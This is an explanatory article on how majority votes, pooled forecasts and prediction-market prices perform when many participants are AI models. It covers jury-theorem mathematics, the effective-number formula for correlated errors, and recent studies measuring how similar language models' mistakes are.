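# Do markets, forecasts and votes still track the truth when most participants are AI systems?

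## Votes, pooled forecasts and prices, and who takes part in them now

An aggregation mechanism is a rule that turns many participants' votes, forecasts or trades into one answer, probability or price. Juries, forecasting tournaments, stock exchanges and betting markets each use one. Scholars have studied these rules since the eighteenth century, mostly because the combined result can be closer to the truth than nearly all of the participants' own judgments. This happens only if participants' mistakes differ enough to offset one another and, in a market, only if somebody knows something the others don't and trades on it.

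Software now places a large share of the orders in many markets. Language models, which are AI systems that are trained on text and produce text, have also begun to vote, forecast and trade, often as many copies of a few models. Whether the conditions for tracking the truth still hold in such a crowd depends on how each mechanism works.

### Majority votes

The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785. Its setting is narrow. A group faces two options, one of them correct. Every member votes for exactly one, and each has the same probability p, greater than one half, of picking the correct one. Members also vote independently, which Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, spells out as freedom from influence by one another and by any outside factor. For an odd number of members n, the probability that the majority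 is right is then

P(n) = Σ (n choose k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), with k running from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the chance that exactly k members vote correctly, and the sum covers every case in which those members form a majority. If each member is right 60% of the time (p = 0.6), the majority vote is right 65% of the time with three members, 75% with eleven and about 98% with 101. When p is below 0.5, adding members makes the vote less accurate, and at p = 0.4 a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

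Members of real groups differ in competence, and Karge notes that accuracy then need not rise with every new member. Independence is the assumption that matters most for AI voters, because voters who get the same questions wrong do little to correct each other's errors.

### Averaged forecasts

The simplest way to pool numerical estimates is to take their mean. Suppose 25 people estimate how many votes a bill will receive, and each is typically off by 10 votes, with errors independent of one another. Their mean is typically off by only 2, because averaging independent errors divides their typical size by the square root of the number of estimates. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that everyone shares. If everyone starts from the same headcount and it is 8 votes too high, the mean stays about 8 too high however many people join.

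Forecasters give probabilities for yes-or-no events, and the usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

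Squared errors have a convenient property. Write f_i for the individual forecasts on one question, f̄ for their mean and o for the outcome. Then

(f̄ − o)² = average of (f_i − o)² − average of (f_i − f̄)².

The pooled forecast never has a larger squared error than its members do on average, and the improvement equals the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 and it happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The pooled forecast of 0.75 has a squared error of 0.0625, and the difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the two forecasts. The second forecaster beats the pool on this question, but over many questions it is hard to know in advance whom to trust. If both had answered 0.75, pooling would not have reduced the error.

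### Prices

A prediction market sells contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the price can be read as a probability. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) gives the example of a Yes contract at 40 cents, which implies a 40% chance. The two largest prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, match traders through an order book, as stock exchanges do. An order book lists standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and quantity. A trade happens when someone accepts an offer, and the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell usually serves as the market's current estimate.

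The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that prices gather scattered knowledge that no central planner could collect. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, describes how this is supposed to happen. A trader who thinks the price is too high sells, and one who thinks it too low buys. The others see the price move, work out what the seller or buyer might have known, combine that with their own knowledge, and trade again. Ideally this continues until the price reflects everything that anyone in the market knew at the start. This is demanding because traders must reason about what others know, and sometimes about what others know about others.

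A price also weighs people differently from an average. A vote counts each member once, while a market gives more influence to whoever stakes more, so a few well-informed traders can be enough to make the price accurate. Galanis cites a 2024 study of real prediction markets by Bossaerts and colleagues, which found that informed traders were a small minority and that markets with informed traders forecast better than those without them.

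Some of a market's efficiency comes from its rules and doesn't require clever traders. Gode and Sunder showed in 1993 that programs bidding at random, constrained only by a ban on loss-making trades, allocated goods almost as efficiently as people did. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, concludes from this that market structure matters more than sophistication. The result is encouraging but limited, because each trader in those experiments already knew what the good was worth to it. The experiments did not test whether prices can reveal hidden facts, which is harder.

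An order book works only if someone is willing to take the other side. For small markets the economist Robin Hanson designed an automatic market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), which always quotes a price and sets it by formula. Let q_i be the number of shares of outcome i that traders have bought, and let b be a constant that the operator chooses. The cost function is

C = b log(Σ exp(q_i/b)),

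with a natural logarithm. A trader pays the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of all such terms, so the prices always add up to 1.

With b = 100 and no shares yet sold, C is about 69.3 and both Yes and No cost $0.50. Buying 50 Yes shares raises C to about 97.4, so the trader pays about $28, or 56 cents a share on average, and the price of Yes rises to about $0.62. If the event happens, the shares pay $50, a gain of about $22. If it doesn't, the trader loses the $28. A trader who believes the true chance is 62%, and who cares only about expected profit, will buy exactly 50 shares, because the next one would cost more than the trader thinks it is worth. Traders therefore expect to profit most by moving the price to their own estimate of the chance.

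The constant b sets how much money that takes. With b = 1,000, the same 50 shares cost about $25 and move the price only to 0.51. The constant also caps the operator's loss, at b log 2 for a two-outcome market that opens at 0.50, or about $69 when b is 100. Researchers who test language models as traders like the LMSR because the models can take turns trading without waiting for a counterparty.

### Two meanings of tracking the truth

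A price can track the truth by being accurate, which a Brier score measures, or by containing information that was not already public. It can be accurate without adding new information. For example, a program that copied the odds implied by interest-rate futures into a prediction market would get an excellent Brier score, but its trades would only repeat information already available from the futures market.

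A writer in Asterisk (2026), who runs the AI forecasting firm FutureSearch, looked at Kalshi and Polymarket questions that help readers interpret economic news. Questions about US interest rates made up 85% of the trading volume, and futures markets and professional economists already forecast those rates. The writer judged that the prices were accurate but largely repeated other sources, only faster.

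*From Iran to Taylor Swift*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a Polymarket account that staked $38,500 on contracts tied to the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. The account made its largest trades hours before a covert military operation became public, and it earned roughly $485,000. Such trades carry private information into a price.

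Markets of human traders are much better at absorbing public information than private information. Page and Siemroth (2021), whose results Galanis reports, examined 664 experimental markets and found that prices reflected almost all of the public information but less than half of the private. Private information is also costly to find, and Grossman and Stiglitz argued in 1980 that nobody would have a reason to pay for it if prices already revealed everything. A language model starts from the public record, meaning its training text and whatever it can look up. It may draw better conclusions from that record than people do, which would improve accuracy. But it is unlikely to add facts that the record lacks unless its owner supplies them or pays for it to find them.

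### Three reasons why participants act alike

Participants may act alike because they run on the same language model and so share its training and blind spots, even if nobody intended them to coordinate. Different models can also act alike because they have the same inputs. If every trader reads the same newswire and the newswire is wrong, traders using different models will make the same mistake. Participants may also copy one another, which economists call herding.

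Jury theorists have a simple model of copying. In the version Karge analyses, each voter adopts the view of a non-voting opinion leader with probability π and otherwise relies on private judgement. If the leader is as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π², so it is 0.25 when voters follow the leader half of the time and 0.01 when they follow a tenth of the time.

A correlation of 0.25 doesn't show whether a shared model or a shared newswire produced it, but the remedy depends on the cause. Adding other developers' models helps when the cause is a shared model but does little when it is a shared newswire. Hiding participants' answers from each other until everyone has voted stops copying but has no effect on similarity that comes from shared models or shared news.

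Copying is hard even to define in a market. Traders all see the price and are supposed to learn from it, which is how the market combines their scattered information. A trader who infers a rival's knowledge from a price move may place the same order as one who blindly follows the move.

### How far AI participation has gone

Automation in finance is much older than language models. Aldridge writes that by the late 2000s, high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most venues. These firms use programs to post standing offers to buy and sell, and earn the gap between the two prices. Currency trading went through a similar change. These algorithmic trading programs mostly follow rules that a firm's staff wrote or fitted to data. They are not language models making judgments about the world.

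Language models have entered markets through retail brokers. Robinhood (2026), an American broker, announced on May 27 that customers could connect AI agents, which are language models set up to act by themselves. At first the agents could trade only shares, using money in a separate account. Robinhood (2026) reported on September 29 that more than 150,000 customers had opened such accounts and that agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day. This is nearly 200 uses per account per day, but the number of orders must be much lower because looking up data also counts as a use.

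The September announcement also introduced agents built into Robinhood's own app, for customers with no technical skill. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models. One OpenAI model is free until the end of the year, and all the agents get the same market data by default. This setup strongly favors the first two kinds of similarity. However, customers write their own strategies, can buy extra data from outside companies, and must approve each trade unless they switch that setting off, all of which work against similarity.

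Prediction markets offer better numbers, because Polymarket settles on a public blockchain. *How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the blockchain data vendor Bitquery, covers 1.65 billion trades by 2.35 million wallets between September 2025 and August 2026. It classes a wallet as machine-run if, in at least one month, the wallet placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. Only 0.5% of wallets met both criteria, but they made 63% of the trades and accounted for 28% of the money traded. The widely repeated claim that AI agents make up over 30% of Polymarket wallets comes from reports based on the account of a company that sells such agents, not from a direct count.

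The machines' share is growing. In August they accounted for 31% of the money and were on at least one side of 49% of it, which implies that roughly an eighth of it changed hands between two machines.

Bitquery's test is strict and measures only automation, so a language-model agent that checks the market every morning and places one bet would pass for a person. Looser tests flag far more wallets as bots. Joshua Della Vedova, a finance researcher at the University of San Diego, labels a wallet a bot if it averages at least 50 trades per active day or makes 1,000 trades in all. Silverman, Popper and Patino, in *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, applied his rule to every wallet active since the start of 2025. According to PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big*, 5% of wallets in that analysis made 75% of the volume.

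A rule that identifies automated accounts by their number of trades probably mislabels some busy humans. In Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user* (2026), 11% of nearly 12,000 accounts, drawn from recent trades on popular events, made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks. Chat apps that let a person bet with one tap also produce trading records much like a program's, according to Dune's *polymarket fast markets*. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) points out that one person may use several wallets and several people may share one.

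Machines' share of the money traded is a better guide to their influence on the price than their share of wallets. Money is very unevenly spread. In *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), the largest 1% of wallets account for 79% of the amounts traded. Bitquery found that machines supplied 55% of the money in markets within 15 minutes of settling, many of them bets on the next move in bitcoin, but only 16% where more than a week remained. People still supply most of the money on slower questions, such as those about wars or tariffs, which outsiders are more likely to consult.

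Most of these bots don't seem to be forecasting much. Della Vedova's paper, summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, splits the returns on 222 million trades into the part earned by picking the right side and the part earned by getting a good price. Automated traders picked the right side 49.9% of the time but still made $133 million by entering early and posting offers for others to accept. Ordinary traders were right 51.3% of the time and lost money. Prices can therefore mostly reflect human judgement even when machines do a large share of the trading.

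Kalshi is much harder to study. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that its trade records carry no user identifier, so outsiders can't count its bots. Oddpool, a trading-tools site, instead requested prices on sports bets 126 times. Thirteen automated market makers responded, and two of them each answered about half the requests. The test was small, was run by an interested party, and covered only one part of the exchange.

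None of these counts separates language models from older software, but language models certainly take part. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave language-model agents real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. According to its founder's account in Asterisk, FutureSearch entered AI forecasters in a play-money market in January 2024 and beat most of the human traders with models that now look primitive. Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools predictions without a market, has run tournaments just for bots.

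Some votes already involve only machines. Karge mentions medical systems that detect COVID-19 or colon cancer by combining the outputs of several classifiers, on the same reasoning that Condorcet applied to juries. AI developers do something similar when they poll several language models to judge another model's answer.

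## What correlated errors do to a vote or an average

Condorcet's theorem and the square-root rule for averages assume that participants err independently. When errors are correlated, adding participants soon stops improving an average and may not improve a majority vote at all.

### The floor under an average

Take N estimates of the same quantity. Each error has mean zero and variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The variance of a sum equals all the individual variances plus all the covariances. Here there are N variances of σ² and, counting each pair in both orders, N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing the sum by N to get the average divides its variance by N². The average error therefore has variance

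σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

The last term shrinks towards zero as N grows, but ρσ² doesn't depend on N, so the variance never falls below ρσ². For positive ρ, each estimate can be treated as having a shared error with variance ρσ² and a private error with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging cancels the private errors but doesn't reduce the shared error.

In the earlier example, the mean of 25 people's guesses about a bill's votes was typically off by 2 votes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, the mean is typically off by about 6.5 votes. Averaging a million people's guesses would only reduce that to 6.3.

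The effective number is the number of independent participants whose average would have the same variance as the real group's. Setting σ²/N_eff equal to the variance above gives

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

For a fixed positive ρ, this approaches 1/ρ as N grows and never exceeds it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 to correct for survey samples drawn in clusters.

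| Correlation ρ | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Ceiling 1/ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 2.17 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.43 | 1.43 |

At ρ = 0.4, going from 10 participants to 1,000 adds the equivalent of about a third of one independent participant. Clemen and Winkler studied this problem in 1985 in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. They found that when estimation errors follow a joint normal distribution, the upper bounds on the sources' combined precision "tend to be remarkably low", and the value of consulting one more source can fall off quickly.

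Correlations usually differ from pair to pair, but if all participants have the same variance, the formula is still exact when ρ is the average correlation over all pairs. Suppose a crowd contains 20 copies of each of five models, and errors have a correlation of 0.8 between copies of the same model and 0.3 between different models. The average correlation is then about 0.4, so the 100 participants have an effective number of about 2.5. More copies of the same five models would keep it at about 2.5, while other models would raise it, but never above 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

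The ceiling disappears if ρ falls as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna work out the case ρ = cN^(−β). The effective number then grows roughly as N^β/c when β is between 0 and 1, and in proportion to N when β is 1 or more. For c = 0.4 and β = 0.25, the effective number is 3.3 for ten participants and about 14 for a thousand. For ρ to fall this way, new participants must differ from the existing ones, so adding copies of the same model doesn't help.

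### Majority votes among correlated voters

For votes, score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A simple model of correlated voters has two steps. For each question, draw a number V between 0 and 1, the chance that any one voter gets that question right. Then let everyone answer independently with that chance. Nobody copies anybody, yet votes are correlated across questions, because all voters do well when V is high and badly when it is low. Average accuracy p is the mean of V, and the correlation is

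ρ = variance of V / (p(1 − p)).

Krishna Ladha modelled jurors in much this way in 1993, with votes that are independent given the jurors' information but correlated overall, according to Kaniovski's *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2008).

The beta-binomial model adds a specific shape for V, the beta distribution. Its two parameters follow from the accuracy and correlation: a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that exactly k of N voters are right is then

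(N choose k) · B(k + a, N − k + b)/B(a, b),

where B is the beta function, and adding this up over every k above N/2 gives the majority's accuracy. For three voters, Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, reduces the sum to

p(p + ρ(1 − p))(3 − 2p + ρ(2p − 1))/(1 + ρ).

The majority's accuracy falls steadily from Condorcet's value at a correlation of ρ = 0 to the accuracy of one voter at ρ = 1. In Zhang's data, three language models that rate stocks have a correlation of 0.96, which puts their majority vote near the bottom of that range.

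In a very large crowd, the share of correct votes approaches V, so the majority is right exactly when V exceeds one half. The majority's accuracy is therefore the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be right than wrong. The table gives the results for voters who are each right 70% of the time.

| Correlation ρ | Three voters | Very large crowd | Very large crowd, Gaussian approximation |
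|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 90% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 72% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 71% | 70% |

The last column comes from a shortcut that treats the share of correct votes as normally distributed, with mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N_eff. The majority's accuracy is then approximately

Φ((p − ½)·√(N_eff/(p(1 − p)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shortcut is convenient because it needs only the accuracy and the effective number, but it is rough when the effective number is near 1. For a single voter who is right 70% of the time it gives 67%. Nearly identical voters are mostly all right or all wrong together, and a bell curve describes that pattern badly.

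Copying can produce the same distribution of votes. In *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, Braha and de Aguiar (2025) model voters who repeatedly adopt the view of a randomly chosen member of the group. In that group, α stubborn members always hold the right answer and β always hold the wrong one. In the long run, the number of correct votes follows the beta-binomial model with a = α and b = β. With seven stubborn members who are right and three who are wrong, each ordinary voter is right 70% of the time, the correlation between their votes is 1/11, and the majority of a very large group is right about 91% of the time. Braha and de Aguiar prove that whenever α exceeds β, the majority of a very large group is more accurate than a single voter but less than 100% accurate.

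### More confidence without more accuracy

The guarantee that a large crowd beats its members depends on assuming a beta distribution and doesn't hold for every pattern of correlated errors. Suppose 70% of questions are ordinary, and each voter gets them right with probability 0.95. The other 30% are traps with a popular wrong answer, which each voter gets right with probability 0.12. Average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.12, or about 0.70. The variance of V, the probability that a voter gets a given question right, is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.12)², or 0.145. Dividing by p(1 − p) gives a correlation of 0.69.

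A single voter is right 70.1% of the time and a majority of three 70.7%. With 101 voters, the majority is right on almost every ordinary question and wrong on almost every trap, so its accuracy is 70.0%, slightly below that of one voter. Adding more voters cannot change this and only makes the vote look more reliable than it is.

About 89 of the 101 voters choose the wrong answer on a trap question. An observer who knows that voters are right 70% of the time and assumes that they err independently would multiply the odds by 7/3 for each vote in the 77-vote margin. That gives odds of more than 10^28 to 1 in favor of the wrong answer.

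Smaller panels mislead in the same way. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimous panel looks the same to its user whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If nine independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous answer is right 99.95% of the time. If the correlation between advisers is ρ = 0.4 in the beta-binomial model, a unanimous answer is right only 88% of the time.

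### When large majorities still find the truth

Full independence is more than the jury theorem needs. In 1992 Ladha proved a lower bound on the majority's accuracy that uses only the average accuracy and the pairwise correlations. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, restate it in terms of covariances. When all voters are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated, it becomes

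(p − ½)² / ((p − ½)² + p(1 − p)/N_eff).

If p stays above one half and the effective number grows without limit, the bound rises to 1, so the majority becomes certain to be right. The effective number grows this way when the average correlation shrinks towards zero as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) extends the idea to a general theory in which a suitable voting rule converges on the correct answer if the average covariance becomes small in a large population.

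If ρ stays fixed, the bound is much weaker. For p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, it guarantees a very large crowd only 66% accuracy, while beta-binomial voters with the same p and ρ reach 90%. Arrhenius and Markström explain that a bound based only on pairwise correlations can be far too low for a particular group.

However, other groups with the same two numbers come close to the bound. In the opinion-leader model that Karge translated into correlations, each voter follows an equally competent leader with probability π, which gives ρ = π². When the leader is wrong, a voter is still right with probability (1 − π)p. If that exceeds one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost always right, even when the leader is wrong. For p = 0.7, this holds when π is below 0.286, or the correlation is below about 0.08. Above that threshold, the majority of a large group is wrong whenever the leader is wrong,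 so its accuracy drops to 70%, the same as a single voter's. This is already the case at ρ = 0.1, although the effective number of voters is 10, as in the beta-binomial case.

### What the effective number doesn't measure

Kaniovski shows that if three jurors are each right 75% of the time and every pair of votes has a correlation of 0.2, their majority may be right anywhere from 70% to 90% of the time. A majority of three independent jurors with the same individual accuracy would be right 84.4% of the time, so some positively correlated juries are more accurate than independent ones.

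The jurors make equally many mistakes in the best and worst cases, and each pair's errors are equally correlated in both, but the mistakes are grouped differently. In the best case, all three jurors are right 45% of the time, two are right 45% of the time, and none are right 10% of the time. Whenever the majority is wrong, the third juror is wrong too, which does no further harm to the vote. In the worst case, all three are right 55% of the time and two are right 15% of the time, but in the other 30% only one is right and gets outvoted.

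Negatively correlated errors can make a group much more accurate. Arrhenius and Markström describe a group in which exactly a bare majority is right on every question, with the members of that majority changing at random. In a group of 101, each member would be right only 50.5% of the time, yet the majority vote would always be right. But large groups can't have strongly negative correlations, because the variance of an average can't be negative. If every pair of members has the same correlation, it can't be below −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of members, or −0.01 for a group of 101.

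The effective number also does not reflect shared bias. If the 25 people guessing the bill's votes all start from the same wrong headcount but otherwise err independently, their effective number is still 25. Correlation measures how errors vary around their own average, so an offset that is the same on every question does not affect it.

When answers are yes or no, a constant shared bias does show up in the correlation between voters' errors. Voters who nearly always predict that a stock will rise are right together when it rises and wrong together when it falls. Zhang proves that as this bias grows, the accuracy of a unanimous prediction of a rise approaches the overall frequency of rises, even if the voters' remaining errors are independent.

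Some correlation is harmless because it comes from questions that everyone gets right. Suppose that everyone gets half of all questions right, and on the rest each voter is independently right 60% of the time. Average accuracy is 80% and the correlation is 0.25, which gives 101 voters an effective number of 3.9. The Gaussian approximation predicts that their majority will be right 93% of the time, but it is right on every easy question and about 98% of the others, or 99% overall. Correlation lowers the accuracy of a large panel's majority vote only through questions that most voters get wrong. A panel with a low effective number can therefore still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes one with an effective number of 2.6 that outperformed each of its members.

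### Real people are the right comparison

Errors in human crowds aren't independent either, because people read the same newspapers and find the same questions hard. If we compared AI voters with Condorcet's ideal jury, we would therefore blame the AI systems for a weakness that they partly share with the people they replace.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) makes a rare direct comparison between people and language models, using three sets of questions about how short texts relate. Ten human answers per question had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, while nine models had 2.2 to 2.5. The human figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The human effective numbers are probably too high, because Kohli counts the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. The gap between people and models may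 therefore be smaller than the one reported.

The accuracy of a group's average depends on how accurate its members are, as well as on how correlated their errors are. In a large group, the variance of the average is about ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between members' errors and σ² is the variance of each member's error. Forecasters with a correlation of 0.4 do as well as forecasters with a correlation of 0.1 if their errors are typically half as large, because halving the errors divides σ² by four. AI forecasters can therefore produce a better average than people even if their errors are more correlated, provided that each is sufficiently more accurate than a person and they don't share a larger bias.

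## How similar the errors of AI systems are, and why

Judging an AI crowd requires knowing both how often its members are wrong and how often they are wrong together. Accuracy is easy to look up, but researchers have measured shared error on a large scale only since 2025, and they use several measures that aren't equivalent.

### Measures of similarity, and how difficulty distorts them

The most direct measure of error similarity is how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions they both get wrong. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would match a third of the time on four-option questions. A high figure may mean that the models share a misconception, or just that the question has one wrong option that would tempt anybody. The measure also ignores how often both models are wrong. It is useless on yes-or-no questions, because two models that are both wrong must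 have given the same answer.

The ρ in the effective-number formula is the Pearson correlation between two models' error vectors, which are lists with a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one. As with the voters whose chance of being right varied from question to question, differences in difficulty raise ρ even if the models err independently on any given question. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time on the easy half of a test and 50% of the time on the hard half have a correlation of 0.19. People taking the same test would show this effect too, so it is not evidence that the models think alike.

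Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They compare the observed agreement between two models, c_obs, with the agreement c_exp expected of independent models that are equally accurate:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the chance that the two models pick the same option if each samples from its own probabilities, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models. For questions with k options, c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1), where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If both averages are 70% and there are four options, c_exp is 0.52. If the models agree on 76% of answers, κ is 0.5. κ still depends on question difficulty, because c_exp is calculated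 for models that err on random questions and spread their wrong answers evenly. On a real test, both hard questions and tempting wrong options raise κ.

### Surveys of hundreds of models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the first of these measures on two public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covered 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM covered 71 models on 14,042 questions. On HELM, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Nearly every pair of models gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. Agreement can be higher on specialised material. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026),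 models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement on errors. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, accuracy mattered much more than the developer. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while a shared developer added only 2.2 points. Accuracy also predicted similarity in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

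Some pairs of models made almost identical errors for no visible reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Using models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee independent opinions.

Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that a common origin could not explain the result.

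As models improve, they stop making careless, scattered errors, and the errors that remain fall on questions that are hard or have misleading options. This could explain part of the similarity. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may choose wrong answers that are closer to the truth. Goel and colleagues found that answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, which counts against difficulty as the main explanation but doesn't address the effect of wrong answers that are nearly right.

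### Newer and stronger models

The 2025 surveys relied on models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average ρ was 0.46 on a mix of mostly easy benchmarks and 0.38 on a harder one. For models from the same developer, ρ was only slightly higher, at 0.53 and 0.40 respectively.

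Multiple-choice tests somewhat understate how often models all fail the same question, because one model may guess the right answer. Chen posed the same 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. Every model failed the same ten questions without options, but at least one model answered each question correctly when options were given.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with reference labels. The errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers, had a correlation of 0.56 on one dataset and 0.60 on another. For five small open models, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29.

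The strong models share a larger fraction of their errors than the small ones do, but they make far fewer errors, so two strong models are wrong together less often. On the first dataset, the three strong models were right 92% of the time and the small ones 66%. Given those accuracies and correlations, two strong models are both wrong on about 5% of items, and two small ones on about 16%.

Mistakes in the reference labels can also make accurate models' errors look correlated. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong and judges otherwise err independently. Judges who score 92% against those labels would have an error correlation of 0.43, because nearly all of them would be marked wrong on the same mislabeled items. Judges who score 66% would have a correlation of only 0.02. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels and saw little change, but they report that test for the small models,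 for which this calculation predicts little change. Bad labels are a less likely explanation on the second dataset. The strong models scored only 71% there, and about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce a correlation of 0.60.

Hossain and colleagues also tried to control for difficulty, using small models' errors to estimate how hard each item was. This barely changed the correlation between strong models' errors. However, the errors of small and strong models have a correlation of just 0.07, so small models' errors are a poor guide to what strong models find hard.

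### Ten copies of one model in a market

Unlike these studies, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) put models in a market. Its ten agents all ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model that Meta released in 2024. They traded through a market maker that used the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) with the liquidity parameter b set to 100. Each question paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from TruthfulQA, a test of questions people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

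Each agent saw the question and the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bought shares only if its confidence exceeded the price, and the fraction of its money it spent equaled its confidence minus the price. For example, an agent with 95% confidence and $100 spends $45 when the price is 0.50, which moves the price to about 0.68. The agents traded in random order for three rounds per question and kept their winnings over a run of 50 questions, so those with a good record gained influence.

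The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten agents equivalent to 1.4 agents with independent errors. On most questions, nearly all of them were right or nearly all were wrong. After thirty chances to trade on each question, the market favored the correct answer 67.6% of the time, while a single agent working alone was right 70.2% of the time. The market's margin of error was about 5 points, so it was no better than one agent but not clearly worse.

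Adding agents didn't help either. In a separate series, markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents were right 67.6%, 68.0%, 66.0% and 69.6% of the time, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, as the formula predicts for a fixed correlation near 0.7. Because all the agents had the same information, the experiment tests whether trading cancels errors, but not whether it would combine facts that different agents hold.

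### Why preference training narrows a model's answers

Begin and colleagues blame preference optimization, a late stage of training. A chat model first learns from a huge body of text, then learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference optimization then trains it on pairs of answers in which one has been marked as better. The version they studied, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one and penalises the model for departing far from how it behaved before this stage.

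In the ideal solution, the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the reward implied by the preferences and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, and the first answer's reward is higher by 2β. Its odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, and its probability from 60% to 92%. Ten samples from the old model would usually include both answers, but nearly all of ten samples from the new one would give the favored answer, whether or not it is correct.

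To test this, Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model from before and after the preference stage. The cleanest comparison uses Tülu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. A later stage of reinforcement learning added only 0.03 to the smaller model's figure, which is within the margin of error. In another pair of models, from Princeton, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the earlier version was right only 54% of the time, and a model that is close to guessing at random will have a low correlation for that reason alone.

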